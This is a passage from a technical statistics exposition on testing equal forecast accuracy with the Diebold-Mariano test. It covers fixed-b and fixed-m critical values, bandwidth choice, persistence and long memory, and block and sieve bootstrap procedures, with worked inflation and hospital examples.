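Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative estimate as zero. This makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test always rejects, and the table shows how many false rejections result. Declining to reject in these cases is the safest simple fix, but it reduces power and adds non-rejections unrelated to how close the forecasts are. The periodogram method, explained below, has the best combination of size and power, but with 16 forecasts it still fails to detect a sevenfold difference in mean squared error more than a third of the time.

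### Critical values that allow for a noisy variance estimate

We could use the normal distribution for the DM statistic if we knew the long-run variance. With 40 observations, the estimate of that variance is noisy, and when it is too low, the statistic is too far from zero. Standard theory leaves out this noise because it relies on the estimate becoming exact as the sample grows. Fixed-smoothing theory includes the noise in the reference distribution, which makes the critical values larger. Coroneo and Iacone apply two versions of this theory to the DM test.

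One version uses Bartlett weights, which decline in a straight line and rule out a negative estimate:

$$\hat\omega_B^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{M}\right)\hat\gamma_j$$

The bandwidth $M$ determines how many autocovariances count. The critical value depends on $b=M/T$, the bandwidth as a fraction of the sample, so the method has the name "fixed-b". For a two-sided test at the 5% level it is

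$$1.9600+2.9694b+0.4160b^2-0.5324b^3$$

With $T=40$ and $M=6$, $b$ is 0.15 and the critical value is 2.41. If the autocovariances at lags 2 to 5 in the inflation example are zero, the long-run variance is 0.51 and the statistic is −1.06.

| Method in the inflation example | Long-run variance | Statistic | 5% critical value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance only, normal | 0.36 | −1.26 | 1.96 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
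| One autocovariance, normal | 0.54 | −1.03 | 1.96 | −0.35 to 0.11 |
| One autocovariance, small-sample correction | 0.54 | −0.99 | 2.02 | −0.36 to 0.12 |
| Bartlett weights, fixed-b | 0.51 | −1.06 | 2.41 | −0.39 to 0.15 |

None of the four methods rejects equal accuracy, but the last interval is almost 50% wider than the first. A researcher who ignored the correlation would overstate the precision of the estimated difference in accuracy between the forecasts.

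The other version, "fixed-m", starts from the periodogram, which splits the variation in the loss differentials into cycles of different lengths. The value $I(\lambda_j)$ measures the strength of the cycle that repeats $j$ times over the sample. Slow cycles reveal how much the mean would vary from sample to sample, so the estimate averages the $m$ slowest:

$$\hat\omega_D^2=\frac{2\pi}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}I(\lambda_j)$$

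This variance estimate is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. Each cycle has a sine part and a cosine part, which give two independent pieces of information about the variance, so with $m$ cycles the reference distribution is a t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. For $m=3$, the 5% critical value is 2.45.

Coroneo and Iacone simulated both versions for one-step forecasts at the 5% level. With 120 forecasts and strongly autocorrelated errors, the DM test that used only the variance rejected a true null hypothesis 13% of the time, and it did worse with 40 forecasts. Bartlett weights with normal critical values reduced the excess rejections but did not eliminate them. Both fixed-smoothing tests and a test with bootstrap critical values rejected a true null about 5% of the time throughout, although strong enough dependence can make these methods unreliable too. With 120 forecasts,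 the fixed-smoothing tests lost very little power.

### Professional forecasters against a random walk

These corrections change some conclusions about real forecasts. Coroneo and Iacone tested the US Survey of Professional Forecasters on output growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate from 1987 to 2016. Over all 120 quarters, the survey beat the random walk for all four variables at short and medium horizons, whichever method they used. The methods' results differed more when Coroneo and Iacone split the data into decades of 40 quarters. This table gives their statistics for unemployment in 2007–2016, where positive values favour the survey.

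| Quarters ahead | Original DM, normal | Bartlett, fixed-b | Periodogram, fixed-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 1.81 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.80 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 2.42 | 2.04 |
| *10% critical value* | *1.645* | *1.98* | *1.94* |

At the 10% level, the original test finds a significant advantage at four of the five horizons, the fixed-b test at two and the fixed-m test at one. The current quarter and one quarter ahead are significant under the original test but not under fixed-b. The Bartlett statistics for both horizons still exceed the normal critical value of 1.645, so the results are no longer significant only because the fixed-b critical value is higher.

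The European Central Bank's survey had only 44 quarters of data. Across two variables and three horizons, its forecasts were significantly more accurate than the random walk in three cases at the 10% level under the original test. Only one of these results, for GDP growth two years ahead, remained significant under fixed-b, and none did under fixed-m.

Coroneo and Iacone conclude that the predictive abilities of both surveys were "partially spurious", but their findings support the narrower conclusion that some of the significant results were spurious. Every unemployment statistic in the table still favours the survey, and 40 quarters are too few to rule out a useful advantage. The stricter tests weaken the evidence that the forecasters were better without showing that a random walk was just as good.

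### Choosing a bandwidth

A bandwidth that includes too few autocovariances misses some of the correlation and leads to false rejections. One that includes too many makes the variance estimate noisier, which raises the critical value and lowers power. With the periodogram, by contrast, a smaller $m$ gives better size and less power.

Coroneo and Iacone recommend $M=\sqrt{T}$ and $m=T^{1/3}$, both rounded down, because these values gave the best balance in their preliminary simulations. The resulting 5% critical values approach 1.96 slowly as $T$ grows.

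| Number of forecasts | $M$ | Fixed-b critical value | $m$ | Fixed-m critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 2.41 | 3 | 2.45 |
| 120 | 10 | 2.21 | 4 | 2.31 |
| 365 | 19 | 2.12 | 7 | 2.14 |

For a year of daily hospital data, $M=19$ covers more than two weeks, enough to pick up a weekly pattern in the loss differentials. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse prefer the smaller $m=T^{1/4}$ when there are only 8 forecasts, made more than three steps ahead. This choice kept the test's size close to 10% even when errors were strongly correlated.

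For one-step forecasts they recommend the 1997 correction instead, because it has more power. With 16 forecasts, it detected the sevenfold difference 82% of the time, compared with 66% for the periodogram. But their one-step simulations had no serial correlation, and the unemployment example shows that real one-step comparisons can have a lot of it. The 1997 correction is therefore a good choice only if the loss differentials look uncorrelated.

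Researchers should choose a bandwidth rule before seeing the results. Trying several bandwidths and reporting the most convenient p-value biases the test, whether the researcher hopes to find a difference in accuracy or no difference.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

A two-sided test rejects equal accuracy when the statistic is far from zero in either direction, while a one-sided test rejects it only when the statistic is far from zero in one chosen direction. In the inflation example, the corrected p-value is 0.33 for the two-sided test, 0.16 for the one-sided alternative that the survey is more accurate, and 0.84 for the one-sided alternative that the bond forecasts are more accurate.

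A one-sided test suits a decision that only a difference in one direction would change, such as whether a hospital should replace its current model with a new one. The hospital has to choose the direction before looking at the losses. If it tests at the 5% level in whichever direction the observed difference points, it will reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time. Running a one-sided test in each direction and reporting any rejection has the same error rate.

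A related test checks whether forecast 1 "encompasses" forecast 2, meaning that mixing in some of forecast 2 would not reduce the mean squared error. The calculation is the same as for the DM test, but with $d_t=e_{1t}(e_{1t}-e_{2t})$, and the test is one-sided because only a positive mean is evidence against encompassing. In the earlier example, the hospital receives exactly 100 patients a day and has one forecast of 110 and another of 90. The two are equally accurate, yet $d_t$ is (−10) × (−20) = 200 every day. The average of the two forecasts is exactly right, so their equal accuracy is no reason to discard one of them.

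The sign of the statistic also depends on the order of subtraction. Lerch and colleagues use the same order as in the inflation example, so a negative statistic favours forecast 1. In Coroneo and Iacone's paper, positive values favour the survey. In R's `dm.test`, the alternative "less" means that method 2 is less accurate than method 1, which is easy to mistake for the reverse.

A quick check is to compare the sign of the statistic with the two models' average losses, because its numerator is the difference between them. Agyekum reports that XGBoost was significantly more accurate than ARIMA three months ahead under squared error, with a DM statistic of 2.69. But XGBoost's root mean squared error at that horizon was 1.156, higher than ARIMA's 1.089. A lower average squared error means a lower root mean squared error, so either the test and the error scores used different months or one of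 the numbers is wrong.

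## Checking for dependence in the loss differences

Every standard error in the previous section relies on one assumption about the loss differential: it behaves in the same way throughout the sample, and its memory is short. Diebold states the first part as three conditions that must hold in every period $t$:

$$E(d_t)=\mu,\qquad \operatorname{cov}(d_t,d_{t-j})=\gamma(j),\qquad 0<\operatorname{var}(d_t)<\infty$$

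A series of loss differentials is covariance stationary if its expected value is the same in every period, the covariance between two loss differentials depends only on how many periods apart they are, and the variance is finite and above zero. Forecasts of 110 and 90 for a hospital with exactly 100 patients fail the last condition, because their loss differential never varies and the DM statistic is 0/0.

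Stationarity alone doesn't guarantee that a longer sample helps. Suppose chance picks one number before the first period, and the loss differential equals that number ever after. All three conditions hold, but the thousandth period adds nothing to the first. The test therefore also needs short memory, or "weak dependence", which roughly means that the autocovariances die out fast enough to have a finite sum:

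$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\lvert\gamma(j)\rvert<\infty$$

Even short memory in the loss differences can make their mean much less precise. In a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), each value's expected deviation from the mean is $\rho$ times the previous value's deviation. The long-run variance is then $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times the ordinary variance. This factor is 3 when $\rho$ is 0.5 and 19 when $\rho$ is 0.9, so 50 loss differences with $\rho=0.9$ contain about as much information on the mean as 2.6 independent ones. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) draws a parallel with investment, where a fund with steady gains is safer than one with the same average gain but long winning and losing streaks.

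### Diebold's defence of the assumption

Diebold concedes that probably no economic series is exactly stationary, but considers the assumption a useful approximation. The errors of good forecasts have little correlation over time. Real forecasts may have more correlated errors, but errors that drift without returning to a fixed level would be an extreme failure.

Even if the losses do wander, both forecasts may share the cause. Diebold's example has two equations:

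$$L(e_{1t})=x_t+\varepsilon_{1t},\qquad L(e_{2t})=x_t+\varepsilon_{2t}$$

Here $x_t$ is a wandering component, such as a random walk, and $\varepsilon_{1t}$ and $\varepsilon_{2t}$ are stationary. Neither loss is stationary, but subtracting one from the other removes $x_t$:

$$d_t=\varepsilon_{1t}-\varepsilon_{2t}$$

This could happen if a turbulent decade made inflation harder to predict for everyone. But the cancellation has to be exact. If the second loss contained $1.2x_t$, the loss differential would contain $-0.2x_t$ and would still wander.

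Diebold gives most weight to the practical point that researchers can check the assumption with standard tools. His other arguments are weakest when one forecast is a naive benchmark, such as a constant, because nobody has tried to remove the patterns from the benchmark's errors, and a competent rival's errors will not have the same patterns.

### What strong dependence does to the test

Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated a comparison of this kind. The outcome depends on a variable $x_t$ whose persistence is $\phi$:

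$$y_t=\alpha+x_{t-1}+u_t,\qquad x_t=\phi x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

The shocks $u_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are independent and standard normal. Forecast 1 is $x_{t-1}$, which follows the outcome's movements but leaves out the constant $\alpha$. Forecast 2 is $\alpha$, the outcome's long-run mean, which ignores the movements. Their errors are $\alpha+u_t$ and $x_{t-1}+u_t$. Under squared error, the expected loss differential is therefore $\alpha^2$ minus the variance of $x_t$:

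$$E(d_t)=\alpha^2-\frac{1}{1-\phi^2}$$

Coroneo and Iacone could adjust $\alpha$ to make the two forecasts equally accurate, or to give forecast 1 an advantage of exactly 1, at any level of persistence. They ran 10,000 repetitions of each setting with 50 and 100 forecasts, using fixed-smoothing critical values throughout. This table shows how often the test rejected equal accuracy at the 5% level with Bartlett weights and a bandwidth of $T^{1/3}$, rounded down.

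| Persistence $\phi$ | $T=50$, equal accuracy | $T=50$, difference of 1 | $T=100$, equal accuracy | $T=100$, difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 87.3% | 4.7% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.2% | 55.4% | 5.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.8 | 15.2% | 15.7% | 12.6% | 23.3% |
| 0.9 | 30.7% | 25.5% | 25.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.95 | 50.0% | 47.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% |
| 0.99 | 79.8% | 79.4% | 76.0% | 75.5% |

With 50 forecasts and a persistence of 0.8, the test rejects equal accuracy about 15% of the time whether or not it is true, so the result is almost no evidence either way. At 0.9, the test rejects equal accuracy more often when it is true than when it is false. The rejection rate for unequal forecasts rises again at high persistence, but only because the test rejects more often in general, and Coroneo and Iacone call this power "fictitious".

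The false rejections occur because the bandwidth is too short. At $\phi=0.9$ with equally accurate forecasts, the long-run variance of this loss differential is about 570. With 50 forecasts the bandwidth is 3, and the Bartlett formula would give only about 180 even with the true autocovariances. The standard error is then little more than half what it should be.

The test loses power for a different reason. Without persistence, the long-run variance is 6 and the standard error for 50 forecasts is 0.35, so a difference of 1 is easy to detect. At $\phi=0.8$, the long-run variance is about 88 and the standard error is 1.33. Correlation over time explains only part of this increase. Larger swings in $x_t$ also raise the ordinary variance of the loss differential from 6 to 34, so the simulation somewhat exaggerates how much correlation alone reduces power.

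Longer bandwidths reduce the false rejections but don't eliminate them. With 50 forecasts and $\phi=0.9$, the test using the bandwidths that Coroneo and Iacone (2020) recommended rejects a true null hypothesis 22.9% of the time with Bartlett weights and 19.1% with the periodogram. Using only the slowest cycle of the periodogram lowers the false rejection rate to 11.2%, but then the test detects a difference of 1 only 35.6% of the time, even without persistence.

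Their theory shows that the effect of persistence depends on the length of the sample, so a persistence of 0.95 is severe in 50 periods but mild in 5,000. When persistence is close enough to 1 for the sample length, the distribution of the DM statistic is approximately the same whether or not the forecasts are equally accurate. Power falls well before persistence gets that close to 1. With independent loss differentials, quadrupling the sample doubles the expected DM statistic for a given difference. If the gap between persistence and 1 shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, quadrupling the sample raises the expected statistic by only about 41%.

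### Why a poor benchmark can be harder to reject

A good forecast may therefore be significantly better than a close rival but not significantly better than a much worse one. For example, suppose the close rival's expected loss is 0.5 higher than the good forecast's, and the loss differentials are independent with a standard deviation of 1. Over 50 periods the standard error is 0.14, so a mean loss differential of 0.5 gives a DM statistic of 3.5. Suppose also that a naive benchmark's expected loss is 1.0 higher than the good forecast's, but the loss differentials have a standard deviation of 2 and follow an AR(1) with $\rho=0.9$. The standard error is then 1.23, so a mean loss differential of 1.0 gives a statistic of only 0.8. A researcher who reads non-rejections as ties would conclude that the good forecast ties with the naive benchmark, the worst of the three.

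Coroneo and Iacone looked for this problem in forecasts of euro-area inflation. They forecast year-on-year inflation one to eight quarters ahead with an AR(1) model, re-estimated on a rolling ten-year window. The benchmarks were average inflation over the same window and a constant 2%, the inflation target. The evaluation covered the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. In this table, a positive DM statistic favours the AR(1) model. The statistics use the two slowest cycles of the periodogram, for which the 5% critical value is 2.78.

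| Quarters ahead | MSE, AR(1) | MSE, rolling average | MSE, constant 2% | DM against rolling average | DM against constant 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.970 | 1.418 | 1.74 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 1.017 | 1.418 | 1.40 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.710 | 1.094 | 1.418 | 0.90 | 1.52 |
| 8 | 1.312 | 1.191 | 1.418 | −0.50 | 0.45 |

One quarter ahead, the constant forecast's mean squared error is more than ten times the AR(1) model's, but the Diebold-Mariano test doesn't reject equal accuracy at the 5% level. The loss differential has a correlation of 0.86 from one quarter to the next, as do the constant forecast's squared errors. The AR(1) model's squared errors have almost no correlation (−0.09).

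The results change with the bandwidth. With the three slowest cycles, the AR(1) model's advantage over the constant is significant one quarter ahead. With twelve, it is significant up to five quarters ahead, but Coroneo and Iacone discard that result because the test rejects too often at such a bandwidth when dependence is strong. With Bartlett weights and the largest possible bandwidth, 44, the test rejects equal accuracy for both benchmarks one quarter ahead.

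Coroneo and Iacone find the non-rejections disappointing and suspect a lack of power. But the 44 quarters contain less evidence than their number suggests. Inflation averaged about three-quarters of a point below 2%, and when inflation stays low for a long time, the constant forecast does badly in every quarter. Even if we count only the first four autocorrelations of the loss differential, the 44 quarters contain about as much information as eight independent ones. The AR(1) model clearly did better in that decade, but it is less clear how much better it would do over many decades, including some with inflation close to target.

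Both benchmarks in the application are highly persistent, and in nearly every version of the test the worse one, the constant, is easier to reject. The application therefore also doesn't show the test rejecting a better benchmark but not a worse one. The evidence for that effect comes from the theory and the simulations.

### The checks, in order

Researchers should start by plotting the loss differential from the original data in date order, because a bootstrap that draws single days at random would destroy the dependence they are looking for. The plot can reveal a trend, a sudden shift, or long runs in which the same forecast has the lower loss. It also shows whether a few periods account for most of the average difference. In the euro-area comparison with the constant, the mean loss differential one quarter ahead was 1.28, but the median was 0.45.

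The next step is to calculate the autocorrelations at a dozen or more lags. If the loss differences are uncorrelated, about 95% of these should lie within $\pm1.96/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.30 for 44 quarters and 0.10 for a year of daily data. How slowly the autocorrelations decline matters as much as the size of the first one. In Coroneo and Iacone's simulated process with equally accurate forecasts, a persistence of 0.9 produces a first autocorrelation of only 0.46, because the shocks $u_t$ partly hide the persistence of $x_t$. A persistence of 0.8 produces a first autocorrelation of 0.26, which looks harmless, but the test's size with 50 forecasts was 15%.

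A unit-root test can then check for the most extreme form of dependence, in which shocks to the series never fade. The usual choice, the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, takes this as its null hypothesis. It has low power in short samples, so a non-rejection doesn't establish that the loss differential has a unit root. For the AR(1) model's forecast errors, the test rejected a unit root only at the one-quarter horizon, although the autocorrelations at several other horizons declined fairly quickly. Coroneo and Iacone interpret this as persistence, possibly without a unit root.

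Rejecting a unit root doesn't guarantee that the DM test is reliable either. For forecasts five quarters ahead, the Dickey–Fuller test rejected a unit root in the loss differential against the rolling average, although the differential's first autocorrelation was 0.84. In the simulations, a persistence of 0.9 was enough to make the DM test unreliable, even though it is not a unit root.

The last check is for breaks and seasonality, which make the expected loss differential change over time. The DM test then rejects too rarely, as Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (2025). A simple first step is to compare the average loss differential in the two halves of the sample. Formal tests can check for a break at an unknown date. Diebold notes that breaks may be compatible with stationarity if they recur in a stable pattern,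 as recessions might. The sample must then contain enough breaks to show that pattern.

For daily data, we should also compare the loss differential across days of the week. In the earlier example, forecast 1 was better by 2 on each weekday and worse by 5 on each weekend day. This pattern gives the loss differential a variance of 10, although its sum over every full week is zero. A test of one-day-ahead forecasts that uses only the variance would treat the pattern as noise and reject too rarely. Testing the weekly averages avoids this, though it leaves 52 observations instead of 365.

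### What to do when a check fails

If the expected loss differential changes over time, a single average may be the wrong thing to test. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, calculate the average in a short window that moves through the sample, and test the largest average in either direction. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss differential is zero in every period, so the test can detect advantages that cancel over the whole sample. Their rule of thumb for the window length is $0.3\,T^{0.65}$, or about two weeks for a year of daily data.

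Applied to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, the test shows that the survey typically beat simple statistical forecasts mainly in recessions, and that the two were similarly accurate in calmer times. The test still requires the loss differential's dependence to be weak and stable, so it does not help with the strong persistence in the euro-area example. Longer windows give the test more power against a small constant difference but make its size less reliable.

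Some series have long memory, meaning that their autocorrelations decline so slowly that the sum is infinite. At long lags, the autocorrelations are roughly proportional to $j^{2\delta-1}$, where $j$ is the lag and $\delta$ is between 0 and 0.5. With $\delta=0.4$, the lag must be 32 times as long to halve the autocorrelation, and halving the standard error of the mean takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much for independent observations.

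Kruse, Leschinski and Will (2016), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory*, show that the ordinary DM test eventually rejects every true null hypothesis when the loss differential has long memory. With only 50 forecasts and $\delta=0.4$, its size was already about 65%, or about 40% with fixed-smoothing critical values. They also show that, under squared error, the loss differential inherits the outcome's memory in full if the two forecasts have different average levels. If both forecasts are right on average, the memory is weaker and may vanish.

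Kruse and colleagues adapt the test by estimating $\delta$ and using it either to rescale the statistic or to choose the critical values. The adapted tests still reject somewhat too often, and estimating $\delta$ well requires a lot of data. Coroneo and Iacone consider long memory a reasonable model for the thousands of observations in Kruse and colleagues' application to stock market volatility, but not for the smaller samples common in macroeconomics. In that application, the improvement in forecasts from adding the volatility implied by option prices was significant under the ordinary test but mostly not under the adapted tests.

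Sequential tests need no assumptions about dependence. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) constructs a "confidence sequence", a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true average difference at every point in time. A researcher can update it after each forecast and stop whenever the answer is clear, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. The paper applies the method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019 and finds that Las Vegas betting odds were more accurate on average than the website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts.

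The method works without stationarity because it estimates a different quantity. For each period, Choe and Ramdas take the difference in accuracy expected just before the outcome, and they average these differences over the periods observed so far. For euro-area inflation, this average would show which forecast had the advantage in 2010–2020, but not which would have it in later decades.

Choe and Ramdas's main method also requires a loss with known bounds. SMAPE meets this requirement for non-negative data, but squared error usually does not. They offer alternatives for unbounded losses, including one that is only approximately valid in finite samples. Because the intervals are valid at every point in time, they are wider than an ordinary interval for one fixed date, and with a few dozen forecasts they may be too wide to support a conclusion.

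## Using the bootstrap to obtain a p-value or an interval

To judge a DM statistic, a researcher has to know how much it would vary by chance if the two forecasts had the same expected loss. The normal distribution and the fixed-smoothing critical values approximate this variation using large-sample theory, while a bootstrap estimates it from the observed loss differentials. The bootstrap can provide a p-value for the hypothesis of equal accuracy, or a confidence interval for the expected loss differential. The two procedures are nearly the same, except that only the p-value requires centred data.

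### A p-value from centred data

1. Calculate the mean loss differential $\bar d$ and the DM statistic from the original data.
2. Subtract $\bar d$ from every loss differential, so that the centred series averages zero.
3. Draw a bootstrap sample of length $T$ from the centred series, in blocks if the loss differentials are correlated over time.
4. Calculate the DM statistic of this sample, with the same formula and bandwidth as in step 1.
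5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say $B=999$.
6. Count the samples whose statistic is at least as far from zero as the original one. The two-sided p-value is this count plus one, divided by $B+1$.

Adding one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the original data as one more sample, so the p-value is never exactly zero. With 999 bootstrap samples, a p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007 because the samples are drawn at random. Drawing more bootstrap samples reduces only this error.

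The five loss differentials in the earlier bootstrap example were 3, −1, 2, −2 and 4. If we treat the days as independent, the DM statistic is 1.2/1.04 = 1.16. Centring the differentials gives 1.8, −2.2, 0.8, −3.2 and 2.8. One bootstrap sample might be 2.8, 0.8, 2.8, −2.2 and 1.8, which has a statistic of 1.45, so we count it in step 6. With so few numbers, we can examine all 3,125 possible sequences instead of drawing at random. The statistic is at least as far from zero as 1.16 in 980 of them, which gives a p-value of 0.31. The normal distribution gives a smaller p-value, 0.25, because it doesn't account for the noise in a variance estimated from five numbers.

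### Why the null hypothesis has to hold in the samples

The effect of centring is easiest to see in the means. In the example, 29% of centred samples have a mean at least 1.2 away from zero, compared with 56% of uncentred ones. If we add 10 to every loss differential, forecast 1 is worse by at least 8 every day and the observed mean is 11.2. No centred sample has a mean that far from zero, which is clear evidence against equal accuracy. But 55% of uncentred samples have a mean that far from zero, because their means cluster around 11.2 and about half are higher. A test that used uncentred samples would never detect the difference, however large it was.

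Hall and Wilson (1991), in *Two Guidelines for Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing*, illustrate this with 20 temperature readings that average 454.6°C. They test whether the true mean is 440°C, which is 14.6 degrees lower. With uncentred samples, the gap must exceed 21.0 degrees to be significant at the 5% level, so the test doesn't reject 440°C. With centred samples, the gap only has to exceed 7.4 degrees, so the test rejects it. Their first guideline is therefore to resample in a way that reflects the null hypothesis, even when the data contradict it.

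Their second guideline is to divide each sample's mean by that sample's own standard error, as in step 4. This brings the test's size closer to the chosen level and changes the conclusion mainly in borderline cases. In the example with five numbers, comparing means without dividing would give a p-value of 0.29 instead of 0.31.

The procedure above takes the forecasts as given. If the test should also allow for the noise in repeatedly re-estimated models, the block bootstrap needs a further recentring, which Corradi and Swanson derive.

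### An interval from the original data

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of length $T$ from the loss differentials without centring them, in blocks if they are correlated over time.
2. Record the mean of the sample.
3. Repeat many times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded means as the ends of a 95% interval.

The interval doesn't need centring because it describes the uncertainty around the observed difference, not the results expected if there were no difference. For the five numbers, the exact bootstrap interval is −0.8 to 3.2. The ordinary t interval for five independent observations is wider, from −2.0 to 4.4, which is consistent with Hesterberg's warning that simple bootstrap intervals are too short in small samples.

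A better interval uses the statistics from the p-value procedure. The researcher finds the value $c$ that only 5% of the bootstrap statistics exceed in absolute value, and reports $\bar d \pm c$ times the original standard error. This interval excludes zero exactly when the bootstrap test rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level.

### Drawing both losses from the same period

An unexpected flu outbreak can increase the losses of two forecasts on the same day. The shared part of their losses cancels in the loss differential, which makes a small difference in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose each loss has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9. The variance of the loss differential is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. Resampling days separately for each forecast would remove this correlation, so the variance would be 2 and the standard error would be about 3.2 times too large.

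Resampling the loss differential $d_t$ keeps the losses from the same period paired. A researcher who resamples the losses instead has to draw all the losses for a period together. The software in *Matrix-Aware Proper Scoring Rules and Significance Testing for Correlation and Covariance Forecasts* (2026) does this by resampling whole rows of a table with one row per period and one column per forecast.

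Separate intervals for the two forecasts also ignore the pairing. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) describes a test that rejects equal accuracy only if two such intervals, each with 97.5% confidence, do not overlap. In the example above, this test would require a gap about five times as large as the paired test does. The paper then describes a more powerful alternative.

Pairing helps more when the two forecasts' errors are more strongly correlated. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of forecasts with 40 errors each and no correlation over time. When the two series of errors were unrelated, one sample variance had to be 1.70 times the other for the difference to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. When their correlation was 0.9, a ratio of 1.27 was enough.

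### Why single days are not enough

When single days are drawn at random, neighbouring values in the bootstrap sample are unrelated, even if neighbouring days in the data were similar. Suppose the loss differentials follow an AR(1) with $\rho=0.5$. By the formula given earlier, their long-run variance is three times the ordinary variance, but independent draws reflect only the ordinary variance. The true standard error is therefore $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73, times the one that independent draws imply. A nominal 95% interval based on the smaller standard error would contain the true value only about 74% of the time.

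A bootstrap that ignores correlation affects the test less than the percentile interval. If the DM statistic's standard error already allows for correlation, dividing by it removes much of the problem in large samples. The percentile interval is not divided by a standard error, so it doesn't get this correction.

### Moving blocks and their length

A moving-block bootstrap draws blocks of $\ell$ consecutive periods and joins them until the sample has its original length. The blocks may overlap, so 40 quarters contain 36 possible blocks of 5. This method preserves the correlation within each block and breaks it only at the joins. Kunsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, showed that block methods become accurate in large samples if the blocks get longer as the sample grows but make up an ever smaller fraction of it.

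In *Bootstraps for Time Series*, a review of these methods, Bühlmann (2002) explains that the block bootstrap's variance for a mean is approximately a weighted sum of autocovariances, with weights that decline in a straight line. These are the Bartlett weights from the DM statistic, with the block length as the bandwidth. We can use them to calculate how much of the true standard error the bootstrap captures when $\rho=0.5$:

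| Block length | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap standard error as a share of the true one | 58% | 71% | 86% | 93% | 97% |

Longer blocks capture more of the correlation, but there are fewer of them to draw from. With 40 quarters and blocks of 20, each bootstrap sample has only two blocks, which makes the estimated standard error very noisy. The block length that best balances missed correlation against noise grows with the cube root of the sample size, so it doubles when the sample is eight times as large.

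The theory doesn't give a universal multiplier for the cube root. Setting it to 1 gives blocks of 3 for 40 quarters and 7 for a year of daily data, which capture 78% and 90% of the standard error when $\rho=0.5$. This rule can give blocks that are much too short. For 814 monthly ozone measurements from Arosa, Switzerland, it gives 9 months, while a method that estimates the best length from the data gave 25. Bühlmann warns that researchers have few tools for checking whether a block length is suitable. Since the best length is uncertain, it is sensible to choose two or three in advance and report the results for all of them.

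The block bootstrap still underestimates the standard error when loss differentials are very persistent. When $\rho=0.9$, blocks of 10 give a standard error only about 62% of the true one.

Moving blocks also under-represent the ends of the series. With 40 quarters and blocks of 5, the first quarter is in only one block, while quarters in the middle are in five. The average over all bootstrap samples can then differ slightly from $\bar d$, so subtracting $\bar d$ doesn't impose the null hypothesis exactly. A circular block bootstrap fixes this by letting the first quarter follow the last, so every quarter is in the same number of blocks.

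### Blocks of random length

Joining blocks of a fixed length creates breaks at regular intervals, so the resampled series is not stationary even if the original was. Politis and Romano addressed this in *The stationary bootstrap* (1994) by making the block lengths random. Their method starts at a random period. At each step it then jumps to a new random period with probability $p=1/\ell$, and otherwise continues to the next period, going back to the first after the last. As Nordman (2009) sets out, the probability of a block of length $k$ is

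$$P(\text{length}=k)=p(1-p)^{k-1}$$

and the average length is $\ell$. With an average of 7 days, one block in seven contains only a single day.

Coroneo and Iacone used this method to compute bootstrap critical values in their simulations, and the size of the test stayed close to 5%. For estimating a variance, however, *Theoretical comparisons of block bootstrap methods* (1999) finds that overlapping blocks are better than non-overlapping ones, and that random block lengths typically give larger errors than fixed ones. Circular blocks of fixed length are therefore a reasonable default for a DM test.

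### The sieve bootstrap

A sieve bootstrap models the correlation over time instead of preserving it by resampling blocks. The researcher fits an autoregression, which predicts each value from several earlier ones, and keeps the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values. The researcher then draws residuals at random and feeds them through the fitted equation to produce a new series with similar correlation. The number of earlier values can increase with the sample size, so the method does not assume that the true process is a simple autoregression.

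When the autocorrelations decay exponentially, quadrupling the data roughly halves the error in the sieve's variance estimate. Halving the block bootstrap's error takes about eight times as much data. But the sieve has this advantage only if the series is linear, meaning that an autoregression with independent shocks can describe it. In Bühlmann's simulations with 512 observations, the sieve was clearly better for a linear process, but it was biased for a nonlinear one, where the block bootstrap did better.

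Vávra (2015), in *On a Bootstrap Test for Forecast Evaluations*, bases a DM test on the sieve bootstrap. The test fits a joint autoregression to the two series of forecast errors, so each error can depend on earlier errors of both forecasts. It then draws the residuals in pairs, which preserves the correlation between the two forecasts' errors, and uses the drawn residuals to generate new errors.

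Vávra imposes the null hypothesis by rescaling the errors instead of subtracting the mean loss differential. In the inflation example, the mean squared errors are 1.80 for the survey and 1.92 for the bond forecasts, which average 1.86. Multiplying the simulated survey errors by $\sqrt{1.86/1.80}=1.017$ and the simulated bond errors by $\sqrt{1.86/1.92}=0.984$ gives both series the same expected squared error. The test then calculates a DM statistic for each pair of simulated series and takes the critical values from the distribution of these statistics.

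Vávra checked the test by simulating forecast errors from AR(1) processes, with 1,000 pairs of series in each setting. This table gives rejection rates at the 10% level when the shocks to the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.25. Each cell gives the bootstrap test's rate first and the ordinary DM test's rate second. The ratios of mean squared errors follow from the simulation's settings.

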